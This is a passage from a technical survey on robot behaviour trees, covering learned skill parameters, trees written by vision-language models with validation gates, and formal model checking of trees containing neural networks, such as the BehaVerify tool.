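All of these experiments took place in simulation. On real robots, researchers have had good results by fixing the skills as well as the tree and learning only the skills' settings. *Learning of Parameters in Behavior Trees for Movement Skills* did this for a seven-joint KUKA arm that moves around an obstacle and inserts a peg into a hole 5 mm wider than the peg. The learning algorithm, CMA-ES, samples sets of values for these settings, keeps the best and samples near them. To prepare for differences between simulator and robot, the method scored each set with varied starting positions and object locations.

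In the obstacle task, the learner set two thresholds in the tree's conditions and the positions of two intermediate goals. Every policy that worked in simulation also worked on the arm, without collisions. In the peg task, the learner set the pressure and the speed of a spiral search for the hole.

| Peg insertion, 15 starting positions on the real arm | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| No search movement | 20% |
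| Random settings | 53% (median) |
| Settings learned in simulation | 100% (median), with some much worse |
| Settings learned on the real arm, about 75 minutes each | 100% (median), worst 53% |

The researchers then combined obstacle policies trained in simulation with peg policies trained on the real arm. The combined trees succeeded in every trial with the hole in its expected place, and in 83% of trials with the hole shifted by 10 mm.

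A convergence proof for a tree does not automatically hold for learned settings, even if the tree's structure is fixed. The thresholds set the boundaries between operating regions, so learning them changes the regions the proof assumes. For example, if the first intermediate goal fell short of the threshold for the next movement, the arm would stop there and the tree would run the same skill forever. Such settings earn a poor reward in simulation, so training is unlikely to produce them, but it can't be relied on to rule them out.

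In *Skill-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Industrial Robot Tasks* (2022), Mayr, Ahmad and colleagues had a planner build the tree and compared the learned settings with those of six human robot operators. For a tighter peg task with three settings, the operators took 32 minutes and 39 trials on average and reached an insertion rate of 52%, against 41% for random settings. The best learned policies reached 96%, were 18% faster and pressed less hard. Those policies were picked from a set of trade-offs between success and force, after 2,800 simulated trials per learning run, while each operator submitted one final choice. In a second task, pushing an unevenly weighted block to a target, four of the six operators found settings that worked from every starting position.

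## Trees written by vision and language models

Genetic programming may need thousands of simulated runs to find a good tree, and a planner needs a table of preconditions and effects. A vision-language model can write a tree in about a minute from a video, a photograph or a sentence, because its training data included program code and descriptions of everyday tasks. But it usually has not been trained on data from the particular robot, so its tree may call a skill the robot lacks or use an available skill when it cannot work.

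### From a film of an assembly

In *Video-to-BT*, a person assembles a set of gears on video and describes the work aloud in English, German or Chinese. The system takes only the steps and their order from the video, whereas methods that learn from one physical demonstration may also record the arm's path. The robot, a Franka arm, already has skills for inserting, engaging and placing parts.

1. A person picks the key frames of the film, and software turns the speech into text.
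2. A vision-language model uses both to list the subtasks, each consisting of a skill and the objects involved. It also lists constraints, such as which gear fits on which shaft.
3. For each subtask, a language model plans a series of actions and then writes a subtree. Every action in it comes with a condition that tests whether its target has already been reached, as in a backward-chained tree.
4. A person checks the subtree. A simulator then ticks it and updates a symbolic description of the world, which the model uses when it writes the next subtree.

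Before the robot starts a subtask, the program puts the results of all earlier subtasks in front of it as conditions. The third subtask might then look like this:

- Sequence
  - Gear 1 on shaft 1?
  - Compound gear on shaft 2?
  - Subtree for inserting gear 3 into shaft 3

If someone pulls the compound gear off its shaft, the second condition fails at the next tick and the robot pauses. The program returns to the subtask that contains the failed condition, has the model write a new subtree for the current situation, and continues from there. The video doesn't need to include this recovery. For smaller problems, such as a gear that has shifted, the tree already contains an action that measures the position again, so the model isn't needed.

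In a planning test on 25 videos, GPT-4o identified 98% of the subtasks correctly at the first attempt and all of them after one round of human feedback, while the open model Qwen-2.5VL-72b improved from 76% to 79%. When the models received the correct list of subtasks, GPT-4o's trees were logically coherent 99% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 61% to 88% with feedback. These models are now old, so the gaps between them matter less than the amount of human help behind every figure, starting with the choice of key frames.

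GPT-4o needed more help to recognise the parts. Without help, it matched all parts in the camera image to their names in only 4 of 15 trials. It reached 15 of 15 after three rounds of corrections, each correcting several parts. Marking the parts by hand in the system's web interface was always correct and may well be quicker.

The arm trials started with correct trees and correctly named parts, so they measure only execution. The tasks had one, three or five subtasks, with 15 trials per setting. The robot completed the whole assembly in more than 80% of trials on average without interference, and the average stayed above 60% in every case with interference.

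| Interference | Share of disturbances handled | Main cause of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving the part that the robot is working with | Not given in the text | Errors in the estimated position |
| Moving a part that the robot doesn't need yet | 100%, falling to 83% in longer tasks | The tracker loses parts or confuses them |
| Undoing a finished step | 84%, falling to 75% in longer tasks | The same |

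The tree's logic wasn't the main problem in any row. Its conditions test the symbolic description, which can differ from the actual state of the parts. When an action returns success, the program adds the action's effect to the description, and it deletes the effect only if the tracker detects that the two parts have moved relative to each other. If "insert" returned success but left a gear halfway down its shaft, the gear would count as inserted until something moved it. Checking the condition again at every tick wouldn't catch the error, because the description would stay the same.

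### Ten thousand synthetic scenes

A general-purpose model needs instructions about the robot's tree format with every request. In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, researchers trained a smaller model, Pixtral-12B, to write trees in that format. It can run on a local computer, and they trained it without real photographs or human demonstrations.

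1. The physics simulator MuJoCo generates a table with blocks and cylinders in random colours and positions, and saves an image and a label for each object.
2. Gemini 3 Flash, a large commercial model, invents an instruction for the scene, such as putting a pink prism on a green box. The researchers set its randomness high to get varied wording.
3. The same model, with its randomness set low, writes a tree for that instruction. It follows a worked example and a list of rules, for instance that the gripper must approach an object from above.

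Generating each pair of instruction and tree took about 11 seconds, so generating 10,000 pairs one after another would take about 31 hours. A script checked every tree against the format's grammar and the list of objects, and found two errors in the whole set. The researchers also read a random batch to look for errors of logic and found no systematic ones, but they don't give the size of the batch.

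The trees pair each movement with a check by putting "gripper at the pose?" and "move to the pose" under one parallel node. The check fails until the gripper arrives, so the tree works only if the node needs just one child to succeed. The format has no field for this threshold, so the robot's software has to set it, and the same tree would fail at its first tick on a robot whose default requires both.

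The researchers tested the trained model on 20 new requests with real photographs. The requests were of the same types as in training, so only the photographs were a new kind of input. The software supplied the label of every object, and a separate system measured positions. The image mattered for requests such as "pick up the left cylinder", which the model resolved correctly.

| Model | Task success on the 20 requests |
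| --- | --- |
| Pixtral-12B before training | 0% |
| After 2,000 examples | 10% |
| After 5,000 examples | 50% |
| After 8,000 examples | 70% |
| After 10,000 examples | 100% |
| GPT-5, without an example and with one | 0% and 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without an example and with one | 0% and 100% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored zero because both wrote their plans as ordinary text or added fields that the robot's software couldn't read, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they plan. With one example in the prompt, Gemini did as well as the model it was used to train. The benefit of the training is therefore a model that runs without a cloud connection, at about a minute per tree.

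The 100% is also a little inflated, because the researchers used these 20 requests to choose the best of 18 training configurations. Even without that selection, a model that fails 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. Another configuration shows that low training error doesn't guarantee working trees. Its error on the training objective was close to zero, far lower than the chosen configuration's, and its output always parsed, but every tree contained fields that didn't belong and none ran.

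The researchers then ran the generated trees on two different arms, a Franka Panda and a UR5e. They report no failures on requests like those in training, but don't say how many trials they did. The model also handled an L-shaped industrial part, although it had trained only on simple shapes.

The model did worse when the task itself was new. Asked to swap two cylinders, it wrote a tree that moves the green cylinder straight to the yellow one's place without first putting one aside. In another test, the researchers replaced the gripper with a suction cup in the robot's description. The model used the new action names correctly, but its tree switched on the suction while the arm was still in its home position, before it had touched anything.

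The third failure came from a request to put "the black object" on "the white object" in a scene with neither. The model invented the labels "black_cylinder_0" and "white_cube_1" and wrote a well-formed tree for them. The researchers argue that such a tree is harmless because the first check on the black cylinder's pose will fail and stop the robot before it moves, but I don't think it would.

It also fails at the start of every normal task, because the gripper hasn't arrived yet, and the movement beside it runs anyway. The robot would stop when the movement skill found no position for the invented label. A program could reject the tree earlier by comparing its labels with the list of objects, as the researchers' script did for the training data.

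The researchers checked the generated trees by hand. They call the lack of an automatic method the "verification gap".

### Small models for the conditions

A vision-language model can also check a tree's conditions while the robot works. In *From Dialogue to Execution*, it does this by comparing images from before and after the preceding action. Large models are slow at such checks. In Moon and Cohen's *Lightweight and Faithful Visual Condition Checking in Behavior Trees*, GPT-4.1-mini took an average of 63 seconds per short game.

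Moon and Cohen used hand-written trees and trained a network with 6.6 million parameters to answer the trees' conditions, questions such as whether the target object is directly in front of the agent. GPT-4.1-mini first provided 1,000 or 10,000 answers per task and training run. The network learned to imitate these answers, then improved by reinforcement learning, with a penalty whenever it departed from them.

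Rewards are difficult to assign because one action may depend on several answers. If the network gives its three answers on the way to an action the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the whole path has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Training raises or lowers the probability of the path as a unit, depending on whether the game went better or worse than expected. An alternative is to treat every answer as a separate move. With the paper's settings, the learning signal then shrinks by a factor of 0.99 × 0.95 for each answer that follows, so an answer five places before the action loses about a quarter of it. Without imitation, the version with separate moves won 19% of games on average, compared with 47% for the version that treats the path as a unit.

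| How the network learned to answer | Average success on seven tasks | Agreement with GPT-4.1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Rewards only | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| Imitation, then rewards with a weak penalty | 79.9% | 89.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards with a strong penalty | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini itself | 84.9% | 100% |

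On a small grid where the agent has to avoid holes in the ice, the network trained only on rewards reached the goal 98% of the time but agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 73% of the conditions. It had learned answers that led to the right moves, whether or not they answered the conditions correctly. An engineer who reads such a tree gets a wrong explanation of a successful policy, and a condition reused in another tree could fail.

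The trained network took 0.09 seconds per game, and all the labels together cost about $97. The tasks were card games and grid worlds, so the method still needs testing on camera images from a robot. Agreement measures how closely the network matches GPT-4.1-mini, which itself made mistakes. With GPT-4.1-mini's answers, the agent crossed the larger ice grid in only 82% of games.

### Giving the planner something to work with

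A generated tree also needs predicates and skills that match the robot. CABTO, which Cai and colleagues used to repair faulty skill descriptions, mainly produces these predicates and skills from scratch. A language model proposes skills with their preconditions and effects, and a planner tries to build a tree for each task. If the planner cannot complete a tree, the model receives a sketch of the unfinished tree and proposes more skills. A vision-language model then writes control code for each skill, and a simulator tests whether the code has the proposed effects.

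Feedback from the planner improved both models' proposals. Across seven sets of three tasks each, GPT-4o's proposals were enough to plan every task in a set 50% of the time without feedback and 90% of the time with it. For the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 43% and 64%.

The skills were less reliable. Each had ten trials:

| Skill | Successes with feedback from earlier attempts | Successes without it |
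| --- | --- | --- |
| Place an object | 8 | 6 |
| Pick up an object | 7 | 6 |
| Toggle a switch | 7 | 5 |
| Close a container | 5 | 3 |
| Open a container | 4 | 2 |

If the attempts were independent, a robot would open a container, pick up an object and place it without retrying any step only 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 22% of the time. A behaviour tree can retry a failed step, but this helps only if the robot can still reach the objects after the failure.

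CABTO's own test for a skill is also lenient, because it allows several attempts and accepts the code after one successful run. A skill that works 40% of the time would pass within three attempts 78% of the time. One success is therefore weak evidence that a skill matches its description, and the planner relies on that match.

### A gate between the model and the robot

In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026), the robot publishes a contract, which is a machine-readable list of its existing skills and their parameters, the permitted control nodes and, optionally, templates for common patterns. One template, for example, is for searching several places in turn for an object and picking it up. A coding agent, which is a language model that can call tools and write programs, fetches the contract and writes a tree without access to the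 code behind the skills.

Before anything moves, a program on the robot called the validation gate checks the tree:

1. Does the file parse as a behaviour tree?
2. Are all its control nodes on the permitted list?
3. Is every leaf a skill or condition that the contract allows?
4. Does every skill have its required parameters, with values of the right type?

If a check fails, the agent receives the error message and can try again, up to five times.

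The main test used 110 tasks in a household simulator, such as searching the pantry and then the fridge for bread. Sixty varied the structure of the job, and fifty varied the wording of the request. The researchers compared Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 with Gemma4:31b, a smaller open model that runs on a local machine, each with and without the templates.

| Model | Templates | Valid at first attempt | Task success |
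| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 108 of 110 | 101 of 110 (92%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 110 of 110 | 106 of 110 (96%) |
| Gemma4:31b | No | 97 of 110 | 55 of 110 (50%) |
| Gemma4:31b | Yes | 99 of 110 | 91 of 110 (83%) |

Without templates, Gemma wrote valid trees for most tasks and solved half of them. It had the most trouble with searches, which need a selector with a fallback branch. In the 12 tasks where the robot had to search two places and put what it found on a table, Gemma solved none without templates and 7 with them. The six skills in the simulator always behaved the same way, so the test doesn't show how well the trees handle a failed grasp.

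The second test used a real Husarion Panther, a wheeled robot with off-the-shelf navigation software. Its 14 tasks ranged from driving to a kitchen entrance to patrolling a hallway and turning to face anyone it met. Both models produced a valid tree for every task, after a retry in three cases. A person watched the robot to judge success, and blocked its path when a task called for recovery. Without templates, Sonnet earned full marks and Gemma lost half a point. Both did slightly worse when given templates, and Sonnet scored 2.5 out of 4 on the longest missions. The researchers conclude that a template's value depends on the task and the skills.

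Some of the trees that lost half a point did nearly the right thing. For instance, when asked to make the robot pan back and forth, the model wrote a tree that spins it continuously.

### What the gate lets through

Across the four combinations in the simulator, 87 of the 440 runs failed. In 14 of them the agent never produced a valid tree, so the gate kept the robot from moving. In the other 73 the tree passed the gate, but 56 trees broke down while running, for example because the robot tried to grasp something with its gripper already full, and 17 ran to the end without achieving the goal. The gate also rejected 12 first attempts that the agent then turned into valid trees.

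| Error | Does the gate catch it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A skill the robot doesn't have | Yes | The name isn't in the contract |
| A forbidden control node | Yes | The node isn't on the permitted list |
| A missing parameter, or text where a number belongs | Yes | The contract defines each skill's parameters |
| Picking up an object with a full gripper | No | Each skill is legal by itself |
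| Searching the fridge when the user said pantry | No | Both are known places |
| No check that people are at a safe distance | No | No rule requires the check |

A sequence with memory also passes, because the simulator's contract lets the agent switch memory on or off and both values have the right type. In the dropped-cube example, this setting determines whether the robot goes back for the cube or drives on with an empty gripper.

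Salfity and colleagues also made ten requests that the robot couldn't fulfil, such as calling a lift. The two models correctly wrote no tree in 26 of 40 cases across the simulator and the real robot. In most of the others, they wrote a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could do, such as driving to the lift and waiting. Such a tree would pass the gate, and a user who sees the robot drive off may assume that it understood the request.

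*BTGenBot-2* (2026) checks the tree as the model writes it, allowing only known nodes and actions. If a failure during execution threatens the rest of the task, the system has the model write a new subtree, which must pass the same check. The new subtree can address failures that the robot detects, such as a skill that returns failure, but this approach wouldn't help with the 17 trees that completed the wrong task.

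*CommandSwarm* (2026), which controls groups of robots, filters the user's command for safety before the model writes a tree, then checks the tree against a list of permitted nodes. The filter can stop a dangerous request, but neither check tests for a missing safety condition, which can occur even when the request is harmless.

In *BT-Agent* (2026), developers write each skill as a small fixed tree, including the safety conditions for starting it and the guards that keep running while it is active. The language model chooses the skill and its arguments but can't switch the guards off. If a robot loses track of its position halfway down a corridor, a guard can end the skill without waiting for the model.

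An engineer could add a similar rule to the contract, for instance that every driving skill must sit behind a "path clear?" condition. The gate could then check that the condition is there. The engineer would need a model checker, such as the one by Serbinowska and colleagues, to show that the condition prevents a collision in every modelled situation. Somebody still has to think of the hazard first, and the robot has to be able to stop in time.

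## Model checking a tree that contains a neural network

Salfity and colleagues' gate checks the form of a tree, whereas a model checker examines its behaviour, whether a person, a search or a language model wrote it. BehaVerify, which researchers at Vanderbilt University released as an installable tool in 2026, can also check trees in which a neural network makes some of the decisions. Serbinowska and colleagues know of no other behaviour tree tool that can do this.

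### What the checker explores

The engineer writes one file that contains the tree, a model of its environment and the properties to check. The model consists of variables and rules for changing them. Leaves write to blackboard variables during a tick, while environment variables, such as the position of a goal, change only between ticks. A state assigns a value to every variable.

The drone on the 20 by 20 grid has six variables: its own two coordinates, the goal's two coordinates, the direction it chose last, and a flag that requests a new goal. Its tree is small:

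- Selector
  - Sequence
    - At the goal?
    - Request a new goal
  - Choose a direction

Between ticks, the environment rules move the drone one square in the chosen direction, unless a wall stops it. They also put a new goal on the grid if the tree requested one. The model is nondeterministic because it doesn't specify which direction the drone chooses or where a new goal appears, so the checker explores every option.

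The drone and the goal start in the same corner. The first tick requests a goal, which may appear on any of the 400 squares. Walls block two of the four directions, so at the second tick the drone either stays in the corner or moves to one of two neighbouring squares. This gives 1,198 combinations of positions, two fewer than 3 × 400, because the drone doesn't move if the new goal is also in the corner. The checker keeps adding states until another tick adds nothing new. It has then found every reachable state, including all 160,000 combinations of the two positions. If it finds a forbidden state, it prints the run from the start to that state as a counterexample. Otherwise, it has proved the property for this model.

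BehaVerify passes this search to nuXmv, a model checker that stores sets of states as compact diagrams instead of lists. The method needs variables with finite ranges. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Robinette and colleagues, 2024) showed that a tree whose blackboard can hold arbitrarily large whole numbers is as powerful as a general-purpose computer, so no algorithm can decide every property of every such tree.

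### "Always eventually" and "can always still"

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. Computation tree logic, a branching-time logic, uses one letter for which runs a statement covers (A for all, E for at least one) and another for when it holds (G for always, F for eventually).

| Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| AG p | p holds in every state of every run |
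| AF p | Every run reaches a state where p holds |
| EF p | At least one run reaches a state where p holds |
| AG AF p | From every reachable state, every run reaches p |
| AG EF p | From every reachable state, at least one run reaches p |

Linear temporal logic, the other common notation, describes single runs, and a system satisfies a formula only if every run does. It has no operator for "at least one run", so it can't express AG EF.

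Let p be "the drone is at the goal". The checker refutes AG AF p with a counterexample in which the drone alternates between flying north and south forever. It proves AG EF p, because the drone can reach the goal from every square.

A nondeterministic model assigns no probabilities to its choices. If the drone drew each direction with equal probability, it would reach every goal with probability 1, and the chance of following the north-south pattern for 20 ticks would be about one in a trillion. The checker still refutes AG AF p, because the model allows the drone to repeat that pattern forever. This is reasonable for a gust of wind or a careless person, whose probabilities are unknown, but too pessimistic for a random draw with known probabilities.

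AG EF is a weak guarantee, since a robot can satisfy it without ever reaching its goal, but it is useful for finding traps. The backward-chained robot that shuttles between the cube and the delivery table violates AG EF, because no choice leads out of the loop.

### Treating a tick as one step

A simple way to describe a tree to a model checker is to make each node visit a separate step. Two ticks of the drone's small tree then take 15 steps, and each state must also include the active node and the status of every leaf. BehaVerify treats a whole tick as one step, which its developers call fastforwarding.

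Take a sequence with three children: the condition "x < 3?", an action that adds 1 to x, and the condition "x = 3?". After the action, x has the value x + 1, so the last condition amounts to x + 1 = 3. Substituting in this way reduces the tick to two formulas:

- The next x is x + 1 if x < 3, and otherwise x.
- The sequence returns success if x = 2 at the start of the tick, and otherwise failure.

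Compilers and program verifiers have long used the same substitution. It works here because each node runs at most once per tick, in an order set by the tree, and the environment doesn't change until the tick ends.

Fastforwarding encodes a whole tick as a single step. This leaves out nothing that matters to the result, because the formal definition of these trees already describes behaviour from one tick to the next. It therefore doesn't need the separate argument for faithfulness that verification tools often need when they leave out detail to gain speed. If a leaf can choose among several options, the step branches into one outcome for each. The engineer can also refer to a value partway through a tick, such as x after the action. In the researchers' tests, fastforwarding gave the same verdict as the step-by-step encoding in every case that the step-by-step encoding finished.

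Serbinowska and colleagues measured the gain on a test tree that they enlarged in stages, limiting each check to five minutes on a six-core Intel processor.

| Nodes | Branching-time property, fastforwarding | Branching-time property, step by step | Linear-time property, fastforwarding | Linear-time property, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 71 | 0.02 s | 0.62 s | 0.38 s | 3.54 s |
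| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s | 1.31 s | 35.49 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | Over 5 min |
| 519 | 0.24 s | Over 5 min | 13.62 s | Over 5 min |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | Over 5 min | 153.65 s | Over 5 min |

In 2024 the group found that BehaVerify was about 100 times faster than MoVe4BT, another model checker for behaviour trees, on trees of 50 to 20,000 nodes. The two tools differ in many ways, so that comparison couldn't show why BehaVerify was faster. The 2026 test changed only the encoding and produced a similar gap, so the encoding probably explains most of the earlier difference.

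The 2,055-node test tree is easier to check than its size suggests, because it has only a counter and one true-or-false variable, which give 8,200 states at the largest size. With fastforwarding, the number of states depends on the variables, not the number of nodes. A published drone tree with a little over 30 nodes has about 7 million reachable states, and one check on it took 87 seconds, nearly 40 times as long as the branching-time check on the 2,055-node tree. For model checking a learned tree, the number of predicates and the range of each blackboard value therefore matter more than the number of nodes.

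### A drone steered by a network

For the test with a neural network, the drone flies on a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles. The tree is almost the same, but a network chooses the direction instead of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. The network has one layer of 1,000 neurons. It takes the coordinates of the drone and the goal and outputs one of the four directions or no move.

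BehaVerify runs the network once on each of the 10,000 possible inputs and gives the model checker a table of the outputs, rather than analysing the neurons. The verdicts are exact because the table covers every possible input on this grid. The table's size depends only on the number of inputs. Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, had compared this method with calculating the network's output inside the model checker. On a small grid, the obstacle check took 0.07 seconds with the table for both 100 and 300 neurons, while calculating the output inside the checker took 53 and 153 seconds respectively.

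The 2026 study checked two properties:

- AG (the drone is not on an obstacle)
- AG (AF (the drone is at the goal) or the goal is on an obstacle)

The second property needs the "or" because the environment may put a goal on an obstacle, where the drone must not go. The researchers trained two networks, one correct on all of its training data and the other on 99.95% of it.

| Property | Accuracy 1.0 | Accuracy 0.9995 |
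| --- | --- | --- |
| The drone never enters an obstacle | Proved in 0.87 s | Proved in 0.95 s |
| The drone reaches every goal that isn't on an obstacle | Proved in 9.24 s | Refuted in 33.15 s |

In the counterexample, the less accurate network keeps choosing an action that makes no progress, so the drone stops and never reaches the goal. If the network outputs "no move" for some pair of positions, nothing changes before the next tick, so it receives the same four numbers. Because it has no memory, it outputs "no move" again.

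A network can imitate its training data very accurately and still ruin many flights, because each wrong answer lowers accuracy by the same amount, however many flights it affects. The second network's accuracy of 99.95% would normally be considered excellent. By comparison, the drone trees that Farooq and Iqbal distilled from networks agreed with their teachers in 97.9% of cases. The grid has 78 free squares, so there are 78 × 78 = 6,084 pairs of free positions for the drone and the goal. If the training data contained each pair once, the second network gave about three wrong answers. Each one can trap every flight that passes through the drone's square on the way to the goal in that pair.

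Test flights could easily miss such a fault. If three pairs trap the drone and no other route leads through them, there is about a 61% chance that 1,000 flights with random starting squares and goals would all succeed.

Accuracy can also be too severe a measure. Where two shortest routes exist, a network that picks a different one from A* is marked wrong, although the drone arrives just as quickly. A network could therefore score poorly and still get the drone to every goal. What matters is where the errors lead the drone. Checking the network's answers one at a time would be enough to rule out a step into an obstacle, but finding out whether the drone can get stuck requires checking the network, the tree and the environment together.

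Errors can also cause collisions. In the 2025 study, the checker found one imperfect network that flew the drone into an obstacle and another that left it stuck. The tree in that study requests a new goal when the network outputs "no move". This wouldn't help if two wrong outputs sent the drone back and forth between neighbouring squares, or if the environment kept supplying the same unreachable goal.

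The counterexample contains the square and the goal for which the network fails, so the repair is straightforward. An engineer can add that case to the training data, or add a branch that hands over to A* when the drone stops making progress. A retrained network needs a new proof because its other outputs may have changed, but here the proof takes less than a minute. The researchers trained the networks for one arrangement of obstacles, and moving a single obstacle would also invalidate the proof.

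### Where the table stops working

The 2025 study also used a larger grid with 6.25 million combinations of drone and goal. The checker took 29 seconds to prove that the drone avoids all obstacles. The check on reaching goals had produced no result after an hour, when the researchers stopped it. The two checks had taken similar times on the small grid, so the time needed to prove a liveness property can grow much faster than the time needed to prove a safety property.

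Another example was ACAS Xu, a system that advises the remote pilots of unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The tree picks one of five networks according to the previous advice, and each network receives the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds. These inputs had 456,775 combinations, and the researchers gave up on the check after ten minutes, although the larger grid had far more combinations. They suspect the cause is that the five tables all affect the same variable.

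Serbinowska and colleagues proved that the aircraft stay at least 200 feet apart in a simulated encounter, but only after rounding the positions heavily. The model also lets aircraft change heading instantly and checks the distance every six seconds, so a collision between two checks would go unnoticed. They present this as a proof of concept, not as evidence that ACAS Xu is safe.

A camera image has far too many possible values for a table. BehaVerify can also translate a network's layers into formulas, but the group reported in 2025 that its attempts with real numbers performed very poorly. When a vision-language model evaluates a condition, an engineer could have the checker try both "yes" and "no" every time. A safety property that passes this check holds however often the model is wrong. Most liveness properties would fail, because the checker would find a run in which the model gives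 the wrong answer forever. To rule out that run, the engineer has to assume that the model is eventually right, and the checker can't test that assumption.

### A battery fault in a published tree

The drone tree with 7 million states is a version of one from Ingrand's *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025). The drone surveys an area, and a memory sequence near the top of the tree looks after the battery:

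- Memory sequence
  - Measure the battery, and land if it is critical
  - Battery not critical?
  - If the battery is low, fly to the charging station

The node above this branch is an ordinary sequence, so the branch receives every tick. The problem occurs when the drone is already on its way to the charger.

| Tick | Battery | Child where the memory sequence starts | What the drone does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
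| 1 | Low | Measure the battery | Sets off for the charging station |
| 2 | Low | Fly to the charging station | Flies on |
| 3 | Critical | Fly to the charging station | Flies on |

The memory sequence doesn't measure the battery again until the flight ends, so the drone doesn't land. An ordinary sequence would measure it again at tick 3, and the drone would land.

BehaVerify found this run when its developers checked that the landing action runs whenever the battery is critical. Ingrand had already proved that a critical battery leads to a landing within two ticks, but his property applies only when a battery-checking node has just finished. That node doesn't run during the flight to the charger, so the property holds then whatever the battery level, and his proofs, though correct, don't cover a battery that becomes critical on the way. In his model, the battery level also seems to change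 only when the tree measures it, in which case the battery couldn't become critical during the flight.

Serbinowska and colleagues say that Ingrand's framework could express the fault too. They think checks that take little effort help because people then test more properties. Someone still had to think of a property that mentions the battery rather than the node that reads it. For learned trees, a property written in terms of the tree's own nodes can miss what the tree misses, so it is safer to write properties about the actual state of the robot and its environment.

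The memory nodes also made the tree harder to check. When the researchers rewrote it in a reactive style, with the stored information on the blackboard, the number of reachable states fell from about 7 million to about 95,000. The time to prove that the drone stays within its height limits fell from 87 seconds to half a second.

### Other ways to prove a tree correct

Ingrand's tool, BT2Fiacre, translates a tree into a formal language for timed systems. Unless the engineer adds details, the checker allows any action to succeed, fail or keep running. On a server with 256 GB of memory, building the 49 million states of the drone tree took 76 minutes, and building the 172 million states of the main tree of Nav2, a popular navigation package for robots, took 96 minutes. Once the states exist, checking most properties takes seconds or minutes. Serbinowska and colleagues ran BT2Fiacre on the drone's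 height limits with a five-minute timeout, and it did not finish, as Ingrand's figures would predict.

The main attraction of BT2Fiacre is that the robot can run the same formal model that the checker examined. Ingrand flew the survey mission this way, introduced battery and localisation faults, and reports that the drone landed as intended.

BT2BIP, a third translator, agrees with BehaVerify that two small published examples violate their specifications. One of them is a Mars rover. Serbinowska and colleagues compared the tools' features as follows:

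| Tool | Branching-time properties | Neural networks in leaves | Truly parallel nodes | Time limits in properties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BehaVerify | Yes | Yes | No | Only by counting ticks |
| BT2Fiacre | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| MoVe4BT | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| BT2BIP | No | No | Yes | No |

Engineers can also prove a property by mathematical argument, without listing states. *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (Tadiello and Troubitsyna, 2022) describes trees in Event-B, a method that starts from an abstract model and adds detail in steps that preserve the properties already proved. The example is a robot that starts 10 m from a wall and must never come closer than 3 m. Its tree is a sequence of the condition "at least 5 m away?" and the action "move 1 m closer".

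The proof has to show that the property holds at the start and that no event can break it. The robot starts at 10 m, which is allowed. It moves only from 5 m or more, so after a move it is still at least 4 m away. The argument works for any starting distance above the limit, including distances too large for a table of states. It would also work for steps of up to 2 m.

Tadiello and Troubitsyna's model assumes that the action takes effect immediately and never fails, and it leaves out parallel nodes and decorators such as the inverter. An engineer also has to describe every leaf by hand, which would be laborious for the 603-node tree that the ABB system learned from demonstrations.

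### Two meanings of "sequence"

A plain sequence in PyTrees has no memory, while a plain Sequence in BehaviorTree.CPP does, as Faconti (2025) notes in *sequence_node.h File Reference*. Colledanchise and Faconti (2023) warn that BehaviorTree.CPP's version without memory, ReactiveSequence, should not have more than one asynchronous child, meaning one that keeps working between ticks.

BehaVerify models trees as PyTrees runs them, so its proof that the forklift never drives while "safe" is false would no longer apply if an engineer rebuilt the tree in BehaviorTree.CPP using that library's Sequence node. Serbinowska and colleagues ran into this mismatch when they recreated Ingrand's tree, and they describe their version as the closest equivalent, not an identical model.

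Even two memory sequences can differ in when they reset their stored position. Serbinowska and colleagues noted in 2022 that a PyTrees memory node resets when any node above it returns success or failure. In the code that Ghiorzi and colleagues published, halting a memory sequence stops its children but leaves the stored position unchanged. For example, a drone's memory sequence might be "take off", "survey" and "land", and an emergency branch might interrupt the survey, land the drone and return failure. When the mission resumes, the PyTrees version takes off again, but the other version starts the survey with the drone still on the ground.

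Parallel nodes have at least three definitions. If one of three children succeeds and another fails, the node succeeds under the M-of-N rule with a threshold of one success, but fails under the PyTrees rule because any failed child makes the node fail.

Generating the robot's program from the file that the checker used avoids most of these mismatches. BehaVerify generates Python code for PyTrees, and its developers have run this code on underwater vehicles and quadcopters. It also generates a Haskell version, so that they can compare the two programs with each other and with the checked model. Ingrand's robot runs the formal model itself. He notes that his translator may still contain errors, so he also proves properties of individual node types, for example that Nav2's recovery node fails when its recovery action fails.

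## Checking a learned tree before deployment

In the model-checking examples so far, a person wrote the tree, even where a trained network made some of its decisions. The same methods apply to a tree that a program has learned. The small delivery tree that Banerjee extracted from a reward-trained policy is a good test case because it has only ten nodes:

- Selector
  - Sequence
    - Battery low?
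    - Memory sequence
      - Go to charger
      - Dock
  - Sequence
    - Not carrying a package?
    - Go to A
  - Go to B

The checks below on this tree are an illustration worked out by hand, and Banerjee did not run them. The battery figures come from his simulator, but the travel times are made up.

### Does a skill run before its input exists?

Some nodes depend on each other in ways that a drawing of the tree doesn't show. For example, one node may compute an object's position, and a node in a distant branch may use it. If the tree can reach that branch without having computed the position, the robot will fail there.

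Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues (2023), in *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees*, look for such faults with a planner whose goal is the fault itself. For a node n that requires data x, the planner tries to reach a state where

available(x) = false and state(n) = running

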